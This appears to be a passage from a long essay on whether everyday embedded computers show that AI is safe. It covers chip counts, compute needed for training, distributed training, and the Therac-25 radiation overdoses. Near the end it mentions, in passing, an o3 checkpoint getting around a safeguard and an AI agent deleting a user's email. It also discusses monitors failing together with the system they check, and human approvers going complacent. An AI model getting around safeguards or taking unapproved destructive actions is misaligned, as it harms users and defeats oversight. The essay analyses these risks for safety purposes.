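A year after the toaster's debut, Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, presented a serious version of the idea in a Scientific American article, *The Computer for the 21st Century*. It opens by claiming that "the most profound technologies are those that disappear". His examples were writing, which people read on street signs and sweet wrappers without noticing that they are using a technology, and the electric motor. Factories once ran all their machines from one big engine through shafts and belts. Later each machine got its own motor, and by 1991 a typical car had more than twenty, which drivers never thought about. Weiser expected computers to become just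 as unnoticed, with hundreds in a room, and called this ubiquitous computing. *Proactive Computing* (Tennenhouse, 2000) summarised the forecast as people using computers as reflexively as they reach for a light switch.

Weiser meant that computers would disappear from people's attention, not that they would become weak or harmless. In the same article, he warns that hundreds of networked computers in every room, all able to sense the people nearby, could support a worse totalitarianism than any before. So one of the main sources for the idea of computers fading into the background doesn't support the inference that people needn't worry about computers they don't notice.

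The name "Internet of Things" came later, and from supply chains. Kevin Ashton, who worked on brands at Procter & Gamble, has said he was fairly sure that it began as the title of a presentation he gave there in 1999, about putting radio tags on products so that computers could track stock without anyone typing it in. (Some histories credit a 1985 speech by Peter Lewis, but the phrase spread from Ashton's circle.)

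### Twenty-one billion devices and an old two percent

Most computers are parts of ordinary products, so the objection's opening premise is true. Transforma Insights' *Global IoT connections will grow from 21 billion in 2025* (2026) estimated that 21 billion IoT devices were active at the end of 2025, almost 60% of them consumer products. IoT Analytics estimated 21.1 billion and Ericsson 22.3 billion. These estimates come from companies that sell market research or network equipment, but all three amount to between two and three devices per person worldwide.

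Most of the devices are as mundane as the sceptic says. Transforma Insights expects electronic shelf labels, the screens that show prices in supermarkets, to be among the largest categories by 2035. About four in five connected devices use short-range radio such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, and some of those can communicate only with a phone or hub in the same building. A count of connected devices therefore overstates how many a stranger on the internet can contact.

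It also leaves out chips with no connection. For those, people usually quote an estimate that PCs use about 2% of the world's processors and embedded systems use nearly all the rest. The 2% figure is associated with Jim Turley, a chip-industry analyst. Turley's *Embedded Processors, Part One* (2002) gave it as the share of Intel's Pentium among all microprocessors sold. Turley's *The Two Percent Solution*, which dates from later in 2002 judging by its sales figures, gave the same share for PC processors in general and cited World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, an industry body, as its data source.

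The number was in print before Turley popularised it. Tredennick and Shimamoto (2000), in *Embedded Systems and the Microprocessor*, compared 140 million PCs a year with possibly more than 5 billion embedded chips and gave the PC share as 2%, although those figures give nearly 3%. A month later, Tennenhouse published a projection from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that PCs and servers would account for 150 million of the 8.29 billion processors shipped in 2000, or 1.8%. This is the best documented of the early figures. Turley (2012), in *Toward a two-processor world*, still gave 2%, but by then as Intel's share of all microprocessor chips.

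Nobody seems to have updated the count, but a rough estimate is possible. TechInsights' *McClean Report February 2025* (2025) forecast an average microcontroller price of $1.01 in 2025, and heise online's *Europe's microcontroller market leaders* reports an estimate of $22.1 billion for that year's microcontroller sales. Dividing sales by price gives about 22 billion chips. Manufacturers shipped about 280 million PCs that year, so PCs account for a little over 1% of the combined total. This calculation mixes two firms' definitions and uses a forecast price, so it could easily be off by a third, but even then the old figure has held up well.

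The meaning of "PC" has changed since 2002, when the PC was the only general-purpose computer that most households owned. Manufacturers now also sell about 1.25 billion smartphones a year, which run almost any program their makers allow. With smartphones included, general-purpose machines make up 6% or 7% of the total. The other 93% or so are still embedded chips, so the sceptic is right about the premise.

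Revenue figures from the same sources make this less comforting. Turley pointed out that PC processors were 2% of the units but brought in half of all processor revenue, because a Pentium cost about fifty times as much as the average chip. The imbalance is bigger now. Nvidia alone earns several times as much from data-centre chips in a year as the whole microcontroller industry does. Someone who counts chips will therefore conclude that computing consists mostly of washing machines, even though most of the money, which tracks computing power more closely, is in data centres.

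The other is about what embedded chips are attached to. Tennenhouse stressed that these processors, unlike those in office computers, would directly measure and change their physical surroundings. He wanted researchers to prepare for systems that react faster than a person can, with people supervising them, and gave antilock brakes as an early success. The chip in the brakes was much less capable than an office PC of 2000, but an error in it could kill someone rather than lose a document.

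### Motors and locked computers

People have argued for decades about whether a device with a chip in it is an appliance or a computer, because the answer affects who gets to control the device. In *The Invisible Computer* (1998), the psychologist and designer Donald Norman argued that simple appliances with one job each should replace the PC. Like Weiser, he started from the electric motor. In 1918 the Sears catalogue sold a "home motor" with attachments that turned it into a fan, a mixer or a sewing machine. Nobody buys a home motor now, because each appliance has its own motor. Norman thought the PC was the home motor of its day, a general-purpose machine that was hard to use for any particular task.

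By 2008 a cruder version of this was common enough to irritate the columnist Jim Rapoza. *Don't Turn Our Systems into Appliances* (Rapoza, 2008) described people who promised to replace everyone's worm-infested PC with something that "just works", like a toaster. Rapoza objected that the vendors would decide what such a device could do. His own video recorder had just installed an update that disabled one of its two tuners, and unlike a PC, it gave him no way to refuse the update or restore the old version.

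The writer and campaigner Cory Doctorow attacked the motor analogy in a 2011 talk, *The Coming War on General Purpose Computation*. He said that when a manufacturer puts a motor in a blender, nobody worries that the blender can still wash dishes. Computers differ because engineers don't know how to build one that runs every program except the ones somebody dislikes. Doctorow described an appliance, such as a games console or a streaming box, as "a fully functional computer with spyware on it out of the box", because the company ships a computer that could run any program and adds software to restrict what the owner can run.

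Doctorow was mainly worried about copyright law. In 2005 the record company Sony BMG had sold music CDs that secretly installed copy protection on customers' PCs. The software hid its own files, and other people's malware soon used the same hiding place. He expected more industries to demand such locks as computers spread into cars, radios and medical devices. He returned to the argument in his novella *Unauthorized Bread* (2019), in which a toaster refuses any bread its manufacturer hasn't approved, until the owner learns how to replace its software.

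Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, drew the line elsewhere. In *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008), he called PCs "generative" because anyone can write and share new software for them, including for uses the manufacturer never imagined. That openness also lets in viruses, and Zittrain feared that people would get tired of them and retreat to what he called tethered appliances, which only their makers can modify, remotely and at any time. In 2006, for instance, an American court ordered the satellite company EchoStar to switch off the recording function in most of the video recorders it had already sold, because they infringed a patent. An appeals court suspended the order, but EchoStar could have carried it out remotely, whereas disabling cassette recorders would have required sending someone to each house.

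Bruce Schneier's *Click Here to Kill Everybody* (2018) is more about safety than freedom. He wrote that an oven is now a computer that makes things hot, and a refrigerator is a computer that keeps things cold, so they have the same problems as other computers. Their software contains mistakes, attackers can exploit some of them from another continent, and one mistake affects every unit of the same model at once. The owner may keep a refrigerator for twenty years, long after the manufacturer has stopped fixing its software.

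### Which way the comparison runs

Calling a toaster a computer doesn't settle whether computers are safe. A sceptic can argue that computers must be fairly safe because toasters are, while Schneier can argue with equal logic that toasters must be less safe than they look because computers get hacked. A toaster is safe because it does one thing and nobody outside the kitchen can operate it, so, as with calculators, its good record carries over only to machines that share those features.

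Norman's side of the dispute may look like the sceptic's natural ally, but a well-designed appliance hides whatever is going on inside it, so the better the design, the less its form reveals. Machine Design's *For the geek who has everything* describes an extreme case, in which an engineering firm fitted a working two-slice toaster with a computer running NetBSD, a full operating system, along with a small screen, a network port and a USB keyboard. This really was a toaster with a keyboard, and its resemblance to other toasters was no guide to what software it could run. (Ordinary keyboards are computers in their own right, incidentally. Turley noted that a PC keyboard contains a small processor that checks the keys and reports each press.)

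If Doctorow is right, "it's only an appliance" describes a restriction that somebody has imposed and somebody else may remove, so the device could do more than its label suggests. Zittrain's point concerns the argument from experience. Ten good years with an old toaster are evidence about the eleventh because the toaster doesn't change. A tethered device can get new software overnight, and its ten-year record then partly reflects software it no longer runs.

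These writers' arguments weaken the toaster comparison, but they don't show that AI is dangerous, and the writers don't use them that way. Doctorow is impatient with predictions of AI doom and wants fewer controls on what people may run on their own computers. Schneier's comments on the 2023 statement made clear that he doesn't expect AI to cause extinction.

### Chips that run one program

"Everything is a computer" is also an exaggeration. It describes a games console, phone or internet router well, since these have fast processors, plenty of memory and an operating system that can load new programs, but it doesn't fit an electric razor. Tredennick and Shimamoto listed razors, blenders and toasters among the products that use most microprocessors, and said designers in that market ideally want a chip that costs nothing. Manufacturers with that aim don't pay for spare memory. DARPA projected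 that nearly 80% of all processors in 2000 would be 4-bit or 8-bit microcontrollers, which handle numbers in very small pieces.

Tennenhouse noted that many embedded processors could be programmed only once. After the factory writes the program into the chip, neither the owner nor an attacker can change it without replacing the chip. In theory, even a very small processor can run almost any program, given enough memory and time, but a razor has neither the memory nor any way to receive the program. Doctorow's description of a "fully functional computer" with a lock on it doesn't fit such a device, because it couldn't run other programs even without a lock. Kevin Kelly, in *Embrace the Swarm*, called the processors in cars, stereos and rice cookers "dumb chips, with limited ambitions", which is still a fair description of a large share of them.

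A smaller share of them is isolated than before, however. Electronic Design's *Help Wanted* (2000) reported that only 2% of the eight billion processors due to ship that year would be on a network (a different 2% from Turley's). At about that time, MIT Technology Review explained that the microcontrollers in microwave ovens and fancy toasters were too weak to handle the internet's protocols. By 2025, according to Transforma Insights' figures, manufacturers were shipping 5 billion connected devices a year, or one for every four or five microcontrollers. The share of processors with a connection has probably grown about tenfold, while the share that go into PCs has barely changed since the statistic first circulated.

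A device's network connection can matter even when its chip does almost nothing. MIT Technology Review described a hot-water pot that the Japanese company Zojirushi was about to sell to the adult children of elderly parents. Whenever the parent made tea, the pot sent a short message to the child's phone, using less than 500 bytes a day. A Zojirushi engineer proudly showed a visitor a message confirming that his grandmother had used her pot that morning. When the visitor asked what she thought of it, the engineer said that she didn't know about the messages and would almost certainly have objected.

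## A toaster's chip and a data centre: what small computers can run

The idea that even a tiny processor could run almost any program, given enough memory and time, is older than electronic computers. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine to define precisely what it means to compute something by following rules. The machine has an endless paper tape divided into squares, and a head that reads one square at a time and is controlled by a finite table of rules. One rule might be that if the machine is in state 3 and the square shows a 1, the head replaces it with a 0 and moves one square to the right, and the machine goes into state 5. The machine keeps following the rules until it reaches a stopping state, and whatever is then on the tape is the answer.

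Turing showed that a single machine of this kind, now called a universal machine, can imitate all the others. The user writes another machine's rules on the tape, and the universal machine looks them up and carries them out. General-purpose computers work on the same principle.

The Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can compute anything that a person can compute by following a definite procedure. Nobody can strictly prove this, because "definite procedure" is an informal notion, but the various attempts to define it have all led to the same set of computable functions.

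The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, a blog post of 2012, defended the thesis with the help of a toaster. Peter Wegner and Dina Goldin had called the thesis a myth, on the grounds that a Turing machine takes one input and gives one output, while an operating system runs continuously and responds to its users. Aaronson imagined spending a decade publishing papers on the discovery that Turing machines can't toast bread, and proposing a new model that accepts bread as an input. He thought this would be true but totally uninteresting. Anyone who wants a computer to make toast can connect it to a toaster, and it will then easily handle the toaster's internal logic, unless the toaster has to solve the halting problem to decide how brown the bread should be. (The halting problem is to tell, for any program, whether it will ever finish. Turing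 proved that no program can do this in every case.)

Both parts of the reply bear on the toaster comparison, although the post is not about AI risk. All computers can in principle compute the same functions, so in that sense an appliance's chip and a data centre's chips are the same kind of machine. Their physical effects, however, come from whatever people attach to them, such as the toaster on Romkey's laptop. A commenter on Aaronson's post added that a microwave oven with a supercomputer attached would still make worse toast than a ten-dollar toaster.

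However, the thesis doesn't show what a small computer can run in practice, because it puts no limit on how long a computation takes or how much tape it uses. In 2012 the programmer Dmitry Grinberg got Linux, a full operating system, to run on an 8-bit microcontroller. He had to add a separate memory module and a storage card, and write a program that made the chip imitate a much more powerful processor. The system took about two hours to reach the point where he could type a command.

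### A training run on an eight-bit chip

The ATmega328P, used on the Arduino Uno hobbyist circuit board, is a reasonable stand-in for the chip in an appliance. Its manufacturer, Atmel, lists 2 KB of working memory, 32 KB of program storage and a top speed of about 20 million instructions a second. According to WikiChip's *ATmega328P*, the chip has no circuitry for arithmetic on numbers with fractions, so it needs many simpler instructions for each such operation. If each operation takes about 200 instructions, which is a plausible guess, the chip can do about 100,000 FLOP a second.

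The largest training runs now exceed $10^{26}$ FLOP, the size at which California's law begins to count a model as frontier. In December 2026 Our World in Data gave the highest estimate for any model as about $9.4 \times 10^{26}$, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. For a run of $10^{26}$, the small chip would need

$$\frac{10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}}{10^{5}\ \text{FLOP per second}} = 10^{21}\ \text{seconds} \approx 30\ \text{trillion years},$$

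which is more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

Twenty billion of these chips, or nearly one for every connected device in the world, would together perform $2 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP a second. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022, has a rated speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI. So the 20 billion small chips would match the speed of about one H100, or two if the H100 works with more precise 16-bit numbers. They would cost $20 billion at the average microcontroller price of about a dollar, while the H100 sold for $34,000.

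This slightly understates what the microcontroller can do, because AI programs can often use small whole numbers, which it handles much faster than fractions. But even if each of its 20 million instructions a second counted as a useful operation, 20 billion of the chips would match only about 200 H100s.

Routers, cameras and phones have far better processors than a toaster, so they can run much more. The speeds this table gives for them are round figures, and individual products can be ten times faster or slower.

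| Device | Operations per second | Time for one device to do $10^{26}$ operations | 20 billion devices, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit microcontroller | 100,000 | 30 trillion years | 1 |
| Cheap router or camera | 1 billion | 3 billion years | 10,000 |
| Phone | 1 trillion | 3 million years | 10 million |
| H100 | 1,979 trillion | 1,600 years | 20 billion |

If people keep a phone for about four years, sales of 1.25 billion a year imply about five billion in use, not 20 billion. Those five billion phones are equal to 2.5 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that 12 to 16 million of these were running. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year, so the total sold is probably nearer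 50 million now.

The combined computing power of phones is still significant. The newest ones contain circuits for AI rated at tens of trillions of 8-bit operations a second. Five billion phones at 30 trillion each would match the combined speed of 75 million H100s, which is probably more than that of all the AI chips ever sold. A lack of raw computing speed therefore can't be the only reason nobody trains frontier models on phones.

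### Memory and slow connections

A model doesn't have to be trained on the device that runs it, and running it takes far less work than training it, so we can't conclude from the 30 trillion years that a small device couldn't run a dangerous model. Memory is a more direct obstacle. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 671 GB, over 300 million times the ATmega328P's working memory. Storing it in the chips' program memory instead would take about 20 million chips.

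It would also be extremely slow. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters to produce each token (a word or a piece of one), and each requires roughly two operations. Even with unlimited memory, a chip that performs 100,000 operations a second would spend more than eight days on each token.

Pooling many devices solves the memory problem only if they can exchange data quickly enough. In the simplest way of sharing a training run, every machine holds a copy of the model and works on its own portion of the data. It then sends the corrections it has calculated to the other machines and receives theirs before continuing. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works this out for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, on home connections that upload 60 million bits a second. Each exchange involves 671 billion corrections of 32 bits each, once out and once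 back:

$$\frac{2 \times 671 \times 10^{9} \times 32\ \text{bits}}{60 \times 10^{6}\ \text{bits per second}} \approx 8\ \text{days}$$

Training takes about 235,000 of these exchanges, so the run would last some 5,000 years, however fast the processors were. Machines communicate at about 500 billion bits a second inside a data centre and 200 million over the internet, according to Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms*. The company trains models over the internet, so it has an interest in closing that gap.

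Engineers have found ways to reduce the traffic. In a method called DiLoCo, each machine takes up to 500 steps by itself between exchanges, which cuts the traffic 500-fold for a small loss in quality. Sending each correction in 4 bits instead of 32 cuts it by another factor of eight. Together, these savings would reduce the 5,000 years to little more than one, although Epoch AI cautions that developers haven't tested many such combinations on a large scale. The loss in quality also grows with the number of machines. Going from one machine to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computing power, and a rough extrapolation suggests that 10,000 machines would need six times as much computation as a data centre to get the same result.

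Another approach is to split the model itself, so that no machine has to hold all of it. Pluralis reports training a 7.5-billion-parameter model this way on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards around the world. Reinforcement learning is even easier to distribute, because machines can attempt tasks separately and send back only the attempts. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to train a 32-billion-parameter model.

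As of December 2025, the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest models trained in data centres. Epoch AI expects that slow connections won't prevent much larger runs, but that organisers probably won't gather enough computers to reach the frontier this decade. The best precedent is Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak it reached $2.43 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP a second, enough to do a training run the size of that for GPT-4, a frontier model in 2023, in about 100 days.

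So the claim that scattered devices can't act as one machine is too strong, at least for devices with graphics cards and gigabytes of memory, but it still holds for the chip in a thermostat. DiLoCo requires every machine to hold a full copy of the model, and even methods that split the model across machines use pieces far too big for 2 KB of memory.

### A few million chips among billions

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* counts roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025. This is the number of physical chips, some weaker than an H100 and some stronger, though the total in H100-equivalents happens to be close. Manufacturers make about a thousand times as many microcontrollers every year, so the hardware behind frontier models is a negligible share of all processors.

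Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the computing power they use. Customs records suggest that 72% of the AI computing power built since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The largest single site is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which its owner was expanding in 2026 towards the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s. At that size, it could perform $10^{26}$ operations in about ten hours at its rated speed. Training runs usually reach only about a third of that speed, so a day and a half is more realistic.

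These figures support the sceptic on one point. Nearly all the world's computers lack the memory and speed to run a model capable enough to be worth fearing, whether or not machines can have wants. The sceptic is therefore right that people need not fear their toaster becoming superintelligent.

The same figures count against the argument from numbers, because AI capability depends on a small and unusual group of machines. A data centre also differs from a toaster in more than size. If we rate the toaster's chip at 100,000 operations a second, one H100 is about 20 billion times faster, and a big site has hundreds of thousands of H100-class chips connected to work on one problem.

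Concentrating AI in data centres could also make it easier to control, which is a better argument for the sceptic than the number of harmless devices. Governments can find a building that uses as much electricity as a city, inspect it, or cut off its supply of chips. Epoch AI points out that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on training over the internet staying far behind the frontier, so they rely on the sceptic being right about scattered devices.

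This concentration has limits. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most resources used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using perhaps 10% to 15%. Much of the rest runs other things, such as the systems that choose posts and advertisements on Instagram. A trained model is also a file that people can copy. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Such a model can run on a few expensive machines, although training it takes a data centre.

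### What phones and small chips can run

People can run large models on hardware they own. EXO Labs, which makes software for this, has run DeepSeek-V3 by linking several consumer devices together. It has also run language models on 25-year-old computers, though the models have to be very small.

A model can use only part of a phone's memory. If half of an 8 GB phone's memory is available and each parameter takes 4 bits, the phone can hold a model with about eight billion parameters, a little over 1% as many as DeepSeek-V3 has. A model that size can summarise messages, translate and hold a decent conversation without an internet connection. Apple's built-in model of 2025 had about three billion parameters.

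The models that fit on a phone have improved quickly. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, released in 2024, had 3.8 billion parameters and ran on an iPhone. Its scores on several standard tests were close to those of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT when it launched in late 2022. Small models tend to know fewer facts than large ones with similar scores, and they are usually worse at long tasks. But even if phones can't run a dangerous model now, that may change in a few years.

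Microcontrollers are much more limited. Many can recognise a spoken command such as "Hey Google" with a model of about 20 KB, which would fit in the ATmega328P's program storage, although running it takes more working memory than that chip has. In 2024 a hobbyist ran a language model with 260,000 parameters on an ESP32, a chip that costs a few dollars and is common in smart plugs and light bulbs. The model could make up simple children's stories and not much else. That ESP32 had about 2 MB of extra memory, a thousand times the ATmega328P's working memory. Appliance makers are unlikely to pay for phone-scale memory just to control a heating element, so the sceptic's point should remain true of the cheapest chips for a long time.

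### Appliances that call a remote model

An appliance with a weak chip can still use powerful software that runs somewhere else. Suppose someone asks a connected oven how long to roast a chicken. A small program in the oven detects the oven's name and starts recording. The oven sends the recording over the internet to the manufacturer's server, where another program turns the speech into text. The server passes the text to a language model in a data centre, along with a list of commands the oven accepts, such as setting the temperature or the timer. The server then sends the oven the model's answer to read aloud, along with any command. The oven's chip only has to record sound, exchange messages and switch the heat on.

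Slow connections barely matter for consulting a model in a data centre. In the 5,000-year calculation, each machine had to move more than 5 TB for every update. A typed question of 80 words takes about 500 bytes, roughly ten billion times less, and even a few seconds of recorded speech is tiny by comparison. So a household connection that is far too slow for training a large model is fast enough for consulting one. Many AI agents also work this way. OpenClaw, the assistant that deleted Yue's email, normally sends its requests to a model in a data centre, and the computer on the desk carries out the resulting commands.

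The processor inside such an oven therefore doesn't show how capable the model answering its owner is. The model could be a small one that only handles recipes, or one of the best in the world. Aaronson's point about attachments still applies, since the model can affect the kitchen only through the oven's commands, although it may be connected to other things elsewhere. The manufacturer can switch to a stronger model overnight without replacing any part of the oven. If the Wi-Fi goes down, the oven loses access to the model but still works as an ordinary oven.

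## The Therac-25: deaths caused by a simple embedded computer

A computer can kill people without a language model or a network connection, as the Therac-25 did. It was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, and hospital staff ran it from a keyboard outside the treatment room. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to at least six patients.

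No official body investigated the accidents as a whole. The standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), draws on lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. One person wrote the software over several years, building on code for an older machine, and AECL's employees could not tell lawyers anything about the programmer's training. The computer was a PDP-11 with 32K of memory, many times slower than the chip on an Arduino. Its program set up the treatment, monitored the machine, and turned the beam on and off.

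| Place and date | Estimated dose, in rads | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of her arm and shoulder |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000 to 17,000 | Died of her cancer in November; would otherwise have needed a new hip |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown, probably much lower | Survived with scars and a minor disability |
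| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500 to 25,000 | Died of the overdose five months later |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | About 25,000 | Died of the overdose three weeks later |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died of complications in April; already had terminal cancer |

The rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a normal single treatment is about 200 rads. A whole-body dose of 500 rads kills about half the people who receive it. These patients received far more, but on a small area, so some survived. The patients' doses were all reconstructed afterward, and the fault behind the Tyler deaths delivered very different amounts when different clinics reproduced it.

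### Eight seconds at the keyboard

The Therac-25 produced two kinds of beam. For shallow tumours, magnets spread a weak electron beam over the treatment area. For deeper tumours, the machine fired an electron beam with about 100 times the current at a target, which produced X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. As Leveson explained in *Medical Devices*, the basic hazard of such machines is that the strong beam may come on while the turntable is in the wrong position.

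Most treatments used X-rays, so the operator at Tyler often typed "x" when she meant "e" for electrons. She was quick at correcting it, and her speed exposed the fault:

1. She entered the prescription with an "x" and moved the cursor to the bottom of the screen. The program then recorded that data entry was complete.
2. One part of the program read the "x", loaded the settings for an X-ray beam and began to adjust the magnets that steer the beam. This took about eight seconds.
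3. Within those eight seconds she moved the cursor up, changed the "x" to an "e" and returned to the bottom.
4. The program was supposed to check for edits while it set the magnets, but a mistake in the code turned this check off after its first pass. It missed her correction, and since data entry still counted as complete, it went on to the next stage.
5. Another part of the program, which controlled the turntable, did read the correction and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.
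6. No part of the program compared the turntable's position with the beam settings. The screen showed the electron treatment she wanted and the words "beam ready".

When the operator turned the beam on, it burned a spot about a centimetre across on the patient's back in less than a second. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't explain. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose was either too high or too low. The radiation had overwhelmed the detectors, so the display showed only 6 of the 202 units she had requested as delivered. She was used to harmless pauses, so she pressed "P" to proceed, and the beam hit the patient again as he was getting off the table. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, so she didn't know anything was wrong until he pounded on the door.

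Leveson and Turner traced the second Yakima accident to a different cause. The program checked the turntable only when a certain number in its memory wasn't zero. A routine added one to that number each time it ran, which was several hundred times during each set-up. The number was stored in a single byte, which can't hold anything above 255, so on every 256th run it went back to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to give the command to set up the beam at exactly that moment. The turntable was still in a position meant only for using a lamp and a mirror to line up the patient, and the machine fired at full energy. AECL fixed the fault by setting the number to a nonzero constant instead of adding one to it.

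### The same error on an older machine

The software error behind the Tyler deaths was also in AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, where it never hurt anyone. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers up to three times a week whenever new students started using it, then stopped for months. After hearing about the Therac-25, he experimented and found that certain ways of editing the screen set off the same bug. The Therac-20 had separate protective circuits that kept the beam from turning on, so the bug could only blow a fuse or trip a breaker.

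Devices like these, which physically prevent a machine from operating unless everything is in place, are called interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 without some of the old hardware interlocks and relied on software checks for many of their functions, but those checks were part of the same program that made the mistakes.

The Therac-25 was dangerous because its program controlled a powerful beam aimed at a person, and nothing independent of the program could stop the beam in time. This is a problem for both sides of the toaster dispute. The sceptic has to accept that a mundane embedded computer killed three people, though anyone applying the argument from kind would have judged it safe because it had no wants. The simple reply that danger depends on capability also fails, because a chess program on a home computer of the time could do much harder things than the Therac-25's program and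 couldn't injure anyone.

A better reply is that risk depends on capability, reach, and safeguards (anything that limits the harm when a system does the wrong thing). The two machines had roughly the same capability and reach, and they shared a bug, but only one had an independent safeguard against it. Looking back at the case after 30 years in *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) similarly argued that whether software is safe depends on what it controls.

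In the expected-harm formula, $p$ was the chance that a system causes a disaster. Safeguards divide it into two factors:

$$p = f \times s$$

Here $f$ is how often the system does something dangerous, and $s$ is the share of those occasions on which the safeguards fail. When a class of new students operated the Therac-20, it had a high $f$ for this bug, but its $s$ was close to zero. The Therac-25's software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, so its $f$ was low, but its $s$ was close to one. Leveson described AECL's mistake as confusing reliability with safety. Capability and reach mainly determine how much damage a failure can do, though a very capable system may also raise $s$ by getting around its safeguards.

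### Why AECL didn't believe the reports

The first patient told the technician, "You burned me", and the technician said that was impossible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him it could not.

After the Hamilton accident, AECL suspected a faulty switch on the turntable, although it could not reproduce the failure. It redesigned the switch arrangement and told hospitals that the change made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. But it admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it wasn't sure of the cause. The Yakima staff believed the figure. When a patient there developed striped burns, they X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL sent them two pages of technical reasons why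 its machine could not have been responsible.

At Tyler, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, found nothing and suggested an electrical fault. The hospital put it back into service, and four days later it fatally injured another man. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator then repeated what she had typed until they could produce Malfunction 54. An AECL engineer couldn't reproduce it until Hager explained that he had to type faster.

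AECL's confidence came partly from a 1983 safety analysis that left out programming errors. The analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without giving a reason. AECL also relied on a version of the argument from experience, telling the Yakima hospital that there had apparently been no similar injuries when it already knew about the one in Hamilton and a lawsuit over the one in Marietta.

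Even a complete record with no overdoses would have been weak evidence that the machine was safe. By the $3/n$ rule, 30,000 treatments without an overdose exclude only rates above about one in 10,000. Conditions were also changing, because fast typing triggered the bug and operators get faster with practice. And the record was far from complete. American auditors found that the FDA heard of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

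### An engineering fault with an engineering cure

A sceptic can answer that all this was bad engineering and has little to do with fears of a global catastrophe. Only eleven of these machines existed, and each could hurt only one patient at a time. Ordinary safety practice also solved the problem. The FDA required AECL to make more than 20 changes, including a circuit that cuts the beam after one abnormal pulse and a separate sensor for the turntable. Ed Miller, an FDA official, wrote afterwards that the agency couldn't be certain it had found every software error, but was confident that the new features would prevent a catastrophe. This is a strong point for the sceptic, because it means engineers can make a machine acceptably safe without fully understanding its software.

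The fix came late, however. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent turntable sensor in September 1985, and the Canadian regulator asked for one in November. AECL didn't install it, and four more overdoses followed. The sensor might not have prevented the Tyler deaths, because the turntable was in the position the operator wanted, but it was designed to guard against the fault that killed the last patient. Ordinary safety practice often improves through accidents, which is tolerable only if the first few accidents are small.

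The fix would partly carry over to a much more capable system. A circuit that limits a beam works the same way however capable the program is, provided that the program can't control anything except the beam. The human weaknesses would carry over too. One clinic's machine reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and staff learned to press "P" without thinking. People who approve every step of an AI agent's work could easily slip into the same habit. A monitor that fails along with the system it monitors, as the Therac-25's detectors did, is no better when that system is an AI model.

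Other fixes depended on how limited the machine was. The turntable had three positions and the beam had two modes, and only two of the six combinations were correct. An engineer can list the other four and block them. Nobody can list every harmful action open to an agent with an email account, a web browser and a credit card. The Therac-25's faults also had fixed locations, so they could be corrected once Hager and others had found them, whereas the developer of a trained model usually has no single line of code to correct.

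The biggest difference is how the two factors combine. If a program does something dangerous once in 20,000 treatments and an interlock fails once in 1,000, together they let through one accident in 20 million treatments, but only if the failures are unrelated. That assumption is reasonable for a fuse, since the Therac-20's software couldn't learn to avoid blowing it. It is less reasonable for a system that plans, which could treat a safeguard as an obstacle, much as the late o3 checkpoint treated its promise about the file-editing tool. A sceptic can reply that current systems are bad at getting around well-designed barriers, but that has to be tested for each new system, while a fuse design needs testing only once. Scale could also differ, because a flaw in connected devices can affect thousands at once.

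### A heart pump controller that restarts

Leveson found in 2017 that much of the lesson had not been learned. Radiotherapy machines were still overdosing patients, and manufacturers in medicine, aviation and nuclear power were still replacing hardware backups with software.

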